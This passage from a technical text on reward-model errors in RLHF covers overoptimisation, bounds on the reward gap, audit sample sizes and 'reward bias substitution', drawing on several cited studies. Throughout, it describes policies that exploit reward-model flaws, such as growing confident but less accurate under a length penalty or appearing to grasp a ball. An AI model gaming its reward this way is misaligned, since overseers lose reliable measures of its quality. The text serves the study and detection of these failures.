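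Suppose two reward models correctly score a at 0 and b at 0.5. The true reward of c is 0.2, but one model scores it at 1, overrating it by 0.8, and the other scores it at −0.6, underrating it by 0.8. Their errors have the same spread on the reference policy's responses. Each model misorders one of the three pairs of responses, so they are equally accurate. The table describes the optimal policy for each model at β = 0.5.

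| Score for c | Error on reference responses | Probability of c | Error on the policy's responses | True reward | Regularised regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 34% | 0.38 | 0.258 | 0.114 |
| −0.6 | 0.24 | 2% | 0.11 | 0.286 | 0.023 |

As the policy moves, the error's spread grows if c is overrated, because c becomes common, and shrinks if c is underrated, because c becomes rare. Since c is a mediocre response, the policy that results from underrating it earns slightly more true reward than the policy optimal for r*, which earns 0.280.

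Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of sampled responses that score above average. They analyse a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. If responses don't share features, the rate at which training raises the log weight of response y is

π(y) × (reward of y − current average reward).

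A response that scores below the initial average generally doesn't gain probability, so the size of the error in its score matters little unless it was the best response. Underrating c is an error of this kind, since the reward model's average on reference responses is 0.09.

A low score for a mediocre response can even speed up training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre response initially gains weight 17.5 times as fast as the best one. Once the mediocre response dominates, the average reward is near 0.8, and training stalls because the best response has both a small advantage and a tiny probability. If the reward model instead scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves directly to the best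 response.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved in this way can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If the best response starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes at least a constant multiple of p^(−14/13), while training on the altered reward takes at most a constant multiple of 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows by only a factor of about 3 as p falls from 1 to one in a million, although the actual slowdown may be larger.

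They also call errors on improbable responses benign. This is compatible with the result that a reward model can be nearly perfect on old responses and still produce a bad optimal policy, because the two results concern different lengths of training. Their theorem requires the total starting probability of the misjudged responses to be below a limit that shrinks as exp(−10B²T), where T is the training time and B here is the size of the largest feature vector. With B = 1, the limit falls by a factor of 22,000 for each additional unit of time. The theorem therefore implies that short training rarely finds such responses, but it gives no guarantee for long training or a large best-of-N search.

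#### Counting only the harmful mistakes

The classification suggests a different test for reward models, called harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrongly ordered pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. In the lease example, the model that overrates c still gets one of three comparisons wrong, but the model that underrates c now has a perfect score.

To see which measure better predicts the result of training, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1B to 3B parameters with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model supplied the "true" rewards. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the improvement in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not help consistently. The theory identifies real differences between errors, but developers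 still can't reliably use such a score to choose a reward model.

A second experiment used prompts with two formatting requirements to test the claim about mediocre responses. One reward gave half a point for each requirement a response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the starting policy met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead a 1.7B Qwen model to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward could lead it to learn both. In other cases, the model learned both quickly with partial credit even where the strict reward failed, so starting probabilities don't determine which reward is better.

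### Overoptimisation

A single overrated response can make true reward rise and then fall as optimisation continues. The table gives the results of best-of-N sampling with the flawed reward model in the lease example.

| N | Average external reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first, extra samples mostly replace the vague summary a with the accurate summary b, but later they mostly replace b with c. The external reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal that the true reward peaked at N = 5.

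Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) that the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models gave higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

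In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, even though these use no external reward model. A 6.9B policy overoptimised less than a 1B one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the implicit reward in such experiments as deviating significantly from human intent at higher KL divergences. It also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

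Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the largest gain in the reward being optimised is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and they say this disproves the square-root law. But if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula also gives a gain of σ√(2 KL). The square-root law is therefore a special case, and it can fail for other distributions.

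#### How far the preference data can take a policy

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons n as well as on the KL divergence. Their model treats each response's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A share p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt. They prove that no method of learning from the comparisons can gain more than

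σ √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pn)).

The KL term is the square-root law. The other term arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses, and the data provide no information about the rest. The policy can at best pick the highest of about 2pn suitable responses, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m). With well-chosen pairs, a policy can provably achieve a constant fraction of a very similar limit, even with noisy labels.

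If p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by a factor of 1.8. The KL divergence at which the data become the tighter constraint also rises, from 2.6 to 8.7. Beyond that divergence, the guarantee allows no further gain, even if the policy keeps moving.

The theorem doesn't explain why true reward eventually falls. In the constructions that achieve the limit, the external reward is the best prediction of the true reward from the data, so the two have the same average under every policy that uses only those data. Optimising such a reward harder can make the gain in true reward level off but can't reverse it. The decline in the lease example requires a reward model that is systematically wrong about the responses it scores highly.

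To test the dependence on n, Aouad and colleagues had a 70B reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained Qwen reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on these labels, then applied best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. The table shows how well four formulas fit the results for the 0.6B models, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

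| Gain grows in proportion to | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √(log n) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log n | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √n | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| n | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment is strong evidence that gains grow far more slowly than the amount of data. It doesn't distinguish √(log n) from log n at this model size, and log n fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger reward models with exact labels, √(log n) fits significantly better, though the difference in R² is small.

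These gains assume that the best N is known for each reward model, but finding it requires the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. The results also come from selecting or reweighting the reference policy's responses, without training a policy. By the usual formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, best-of-N at N = 8,192 has a KL divergence of 8, whereas some summarisation runs reach several tens.

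## When a bound is informative

For the policy in the three-response lease example, the disagreement of 0.08 and the reward-model error of 0.39 limit the reward gap to 0.47. That number means little without something to compare it with. The easiest test is whether the limit is tighter than what an analyst would know without a reward model. A harder test compares the limit with the spread of the true reward, and the hardest compares the possible error in one margin with the margin itself.

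### Beating what the analyst already knows

Suppose the analyst knows only that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 for every response. Under Bradley–Terry, this means raters never favour one response by more than 73 to 27. The spread of r* is at most 0.5, half its range. The implicit reward has a spread of 0.45 on the policy's own responses, so by the triangle inequality the gap is at most 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. A limit of 0.47 is a real improvement on that.

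A bound that fails this test is vacuous, and a bound can easily fail when the policy drifts from the reference policy. If people judged only the reference policy's responses, the bound is 0.08 + κ × 0.24, which exceeds 0.95 once κ passes 3.6. If κ is the square root of the largest density ratio, this happens when the policy writes some response 13 times as often as the reference policy does. A 200-token response reaches that ratio if the log probabilities of its tokens rise by an average of only 0.013.

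### Beating a constant reward

The true reward r* has a spread of 0.20 on the trained policy's responses. Any reward that scores every response equally therefore has a gap of 0.20, including the reference policy's implicit reward, which is zero everywhere. A bound of 0.47 is too loose to show that training brought the implicit reward closer to r*. The actual gap is 0.45, so training did not bring it closer.

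In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the spread of r*. If S is the spread of the external reward, the spread of r* is at least S − M. The bound D + M is therefore below it whenever

D + 2M < S.

For the flawed reward model, the left side is 0.87 and S is 0.42. Even a policy that agrees perfectly with its reward model passes this test only if the reward model's error is less than half its spread.

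With an accurate reward model, one can also prove that a policy fails. The better lease model, which scores c at 0.3, gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the gap. Its spread is 0.20 and its error is 0.05, so the spread of r* is at most 0.25. Because the gap is larger than that, the policy's implicit reward is further from r* than a constant would be.

### Certifying a single comparison

Suppose the reward model's margin for a pair of responses is wrong by at most e. The implicit margin is then wrong by at most e plus the difference between the two margins. If the implicit margin is larger in magnitude than this sum, the true margin must have the same sign, and the comparison is certified.

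| Comparison | Implicit margin | External margin | Reward-model error e | Possible error | Certified? | True margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b over a | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.50 |
| c over a | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Yes | 0.20 |
| c over b | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 | No | −0.30 |

The comparison that fails is the one the policy gets wrong, since c has the wrong notice period and b is accurate.

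If only the order matters, a simpler test is enough. If the external margin exceeds e, it establishes the true order, and the analyst only has to check that the policy gives the same order. This test is never harder to pass than comparing the implicit margin with its possible error. For example, with an implicit margin of 0.2, an external margin of 0.5 and e = 0.2, the possible error is 0.5, so the implicit margin is too small to establish the order, but the external margin is large enough because it exceeds e.

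The values of e in the table were calculated using r*. An analyst usually has only a limit on the spread, G, which supports a weaker claim about random pairs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of random pairs with a margin error of t or more is at most 2G²/t². With G at its limit of 0.47, up to 45% of pairs could have a margin error of 1 or more. Reducing that share to 5% requires a limit of 0.16. Even that limit doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular pair, and the pairs with the largest implicit margins may well have more than their share of the errors.

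### Running an audit

To audit the bound, the analyst samples two responses from the deployed policy, at its deployed settings, for each of several thousand prompts and asks a rater to choose between them. Other raters judge some of the pairs again, because the limit on M comes from the excess loss, which can't be estimated from one label per pair. The analyst also computes D on the policy's responses to these prompts. Both terms then use the current policy's distribution, so the bound needs no drift factor.

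Suppose two raters label each of 10,000 pairs, and all true and external margins lie between −2 and 2. The reward model has a log loss of 0.60 on these pairs, and the raters disagree on 41% of them. Ignoring sampling error, the excess loss is at most 0.60 − 1.39 × 0.41 = 0.03, so M is at most 0.55.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance for sampling error. If n independent values all lie in a range of width w, the chance that their average misses the true average by more than t is at most

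2 exp(−2nt²/w²).

The log loss has a range of 2 here. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each estimate adds 0.027 for the loss and 0.019 for the raters' disagreement, which raises the limit on M to 0.86. Without labels, M could have been as large as 2, so the audit was informative. But the spread of r* can't exceed 1 when margins stay within 2, so this limit can guarantee at most a small improvement over a constant reward.

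Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little the values usually vary, so methods that use the observed variance often give narrower intervals. The analyst can get an interval for D by resampling whole prompts with replacement and recomputing the estimate each time. If the limits on the loss, the rater disagreement and D each fail 2.5% of the time, the whole bound can fail up to 7.5% of the time, because the chances of error can add up.

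Repeated labels are especially important where experts disagree. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. If the raters' differences were independent noise, reaching a reliability of 0.8 by averaging would require 9 to 40 raters per response. But interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging would mix those frameworks without showing which one a patient needs.

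Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that datasets encode different preferences. On the relevant parts of each dataset, a rule that favors neutrality over information matched 58% of the human labels in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A limit on M from one group of raters may not hold for another, so the audit report should state who the raters were.

### How many labels an audit needs

An error rate is an average of zeros and ones, so w = 1. Setting the chance of a miss to 5% and solving for n gives

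n = log(40) / (2t²).

Estimating the rate to within 0.05 therefore takes about 740 labels, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. The labels have to be independent, so ten labels on responses to the same prompt give less information than ten on responses to different prompts.

The errors also have to be identifiable. When the true margin is 1, about 27% of the raters' choices will contradict even a perfect reward model, so the share of contradicting choices is not the model's error rate. An error such as a wrong notice period is easier to count, because a careful rater can check it against the lease.

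Detecting rare failures takes many more labels. If n labels contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.4% for 740 labels. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labels with no failures, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 and is otherwise perfect. A sample of 740 has a 48% chance of missing this fault, even though the fault alone makes M equal to 0.32. Raters can use high conflict scores to find likely faults, but they still need a random sample to bound the failure rate.

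### Results by prompt type

An average can hide a bad result on one kind of prompt. If M is 0.1 on 90% of prompts and 1.0 on the rest, the root mean square over all prompts is 0.33, which is far from the value for either group.

The accuracy of real reward models varies with the subject. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one response that meets the user's own criteria and one that avoids them. InternLM2-7B, an open reward model, chose correctly on 66% of pairs about arts and entertainment and 75% of pairs about society and culture. Each subject has between 767 and 1,074 pairs, so by Hoeffding's inequality each accuracy is within about 5 points of its true value.

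Gemini-3-Flash had the best overall result, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Like most of the models, it did not see the user's profile, so the task was partly guesswork. It had also written the responses, which may have helped it. Human raters also rated the rejected responses somewhat lower on general helpfulness, so some correct choices may reflect ordinary quality rather than the user's preferences.

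Testing many prompt types raises the chance of a false alarm. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models under ten kinds of change, such as typos in the prompt or a different response style. For each pair of responses, it compares the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice before and after the change. It then randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce an average drop that large. A model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect is larger than the user's tolerance. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems found.

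This test finds weaknesses, but it can't establish a small M. The flawed lease model gives the accurate summary b a 38% chance of beating c, and it passes the test if typos leave that figure at 38%. A tiny drop can also count as a large effect if it is almost the same on every pair, because the effect size divides the average drop by its standard deviation.

Limiting the share of false alarms is also weaker than making a bound hold for every prompt type at once. For ten types, the analyst can allow each estimated error rate a 0.5% chance of being off by more than 0.05. This takes about 1,200 labels per type, or 12,000 in total.

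### Biases that move

Many developers test reward models on a fixed set of responses, then retest them after correcting a known bias. A common correction estimates how strongly the external reward depends on a feature such as length, then subtracts that feature's contribution. Training may then exploit another feature instead, such as how confident a response sounds. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that it's impossible to tell from scores on a fixed audit set whether a bias was removed or moved to another feature, even if the set includes every response's true reward.

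A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all normally distributed with a variance of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is quality alone, while the external reward is the sum of all three. At β = 1, including length in the reward raises the average of each feature by its covariance with length. Removing length from the reward undoes these changes. The table shows the results for four reference policies in which confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

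| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit set, the same true reward and the same two versions of the external reward. Any score computed only from these is therefore the same in every row, including accuracy, win rates, M on old responses and any regret bound that uses only the audit data. The full bound D + κM can differ between rows because D and κ depend on the current policy.

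The theorem requires an audit set that doesn't come from the reference policy, since four different reference policies couldn't all have produced the same set. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and have true rewards, the analyst can reweight them to predict the optimal policy's true reward. Large weights would make that prediction unreliable for the same reasons they make drift factors unreliable.

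#### Testing the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that samples from the policies trained before and after the correction are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined as averages over those samples. An analyst still needs true rewards for the new responses and a list of features to track, and a bias outside that list can grow unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing the correction with two reference policies of different origins.

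To test whether substitution happens in practice, they trained a 3B Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The average response was 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the largest one. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

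The experiment is good evidence that the length penalty caused the damage. It is weaker evidence that rising confidence was responsible, because confidence rose only slightly and shorter answers may have hurt accuracy directly. Either way, an audit that checked only length would have missed the problem.

Published corrections can have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues tested one on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, the four strongest models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. They also surveyed 30 papers on reward-model biases. Twelve reported a higher true reward on the policy's own responses, but none measured enough other features to rule out substitution.

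### A second reward model as the truth

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use a second reward model in place of the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton popularised this approach with their experiments on overoptimisation. Their "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. The training sets contained up to 90,000 comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that the gold model is usually much larger to imitate a real setting, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully.

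With a gold model g, the analyst can compute the spread of r̂ − g exactly. But the triangle inequality then gives

M ≤ (spread of r̂ − g) + (spread of g − r*),

and the last term is as unobservable as M was. Suppose a gold model shares the flawed lease model's weakness for polish and scores c at 0.9. The two models differ by a spread of only 0.05, so the audit would put the reward gap at no more than 0.13. This is well below the gold model's own spread of 0.37, so the policy would appear to pass the test against a constant reward. The actual gap is 0.45.

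Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because of correlations between reward models. Their labels also had no noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that human preferences vary more than a model's judgements. Noise-free labels don't determine the size of the margins, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale their reward models afterwards using the gold model's win probabilities. An analyst using human labels would need repeated labels to rescale a reward model this way.

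A third model can expose some of the shared errors. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) calls a policy "hacked" if its results improve according to the gold model but get worse according to GPT-4. This check only detects errors that GPT-4 doesn't share.

Gold models are still useful for experiments on the bound. When g is the true reward by definition, researchers can compute every term and check how tight the bound is and how fast it loosens as a policy drifts. The results show how well one model can stand in for another, but they don't provide a value of M for people.

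Human labels have a related weakness. Gao and colleagues note that raters may choose a response that only appears to do what they want, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even if an audit used many raters, they would still have rewarded that behaviour if they all saw it from the same angle.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Answer keys for mathematics and tests for code don't depend on raters or another model, so the analyst can collect the thousands of labels that a narrow interval requires.

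Correctness is only part of what people want, though, and a low error on mathematics doesn't limit the error on lease summaries. The choice of benchmark matters even among factual tasks. In the length-penalty experiment, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, but an analyst who checked only MMLU would have seen no harm.

Open-ended responses often contain some facts that a program or a careful reader can check, such as the notice period in the lease example. Suppose the analyst confirms that c gets the notice period wrong and assumes that tenants would prefer the accurate summary b. The true margin of c over b is then negative, but the reward model's margin is 0.5, so its error on this pair is at least 0.5. A random pair of the policy's responses contains one b and one c 24% of the time, so M is at least √(0.24 × 0.5² / 2) = 0.17. Since D is 0.08, the reward gap is at least 0.09. Such a check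 can prove that a gap exists, but it gives no upper limit on M, because a summary can state the right notice period and still mislead the tenant about something else.
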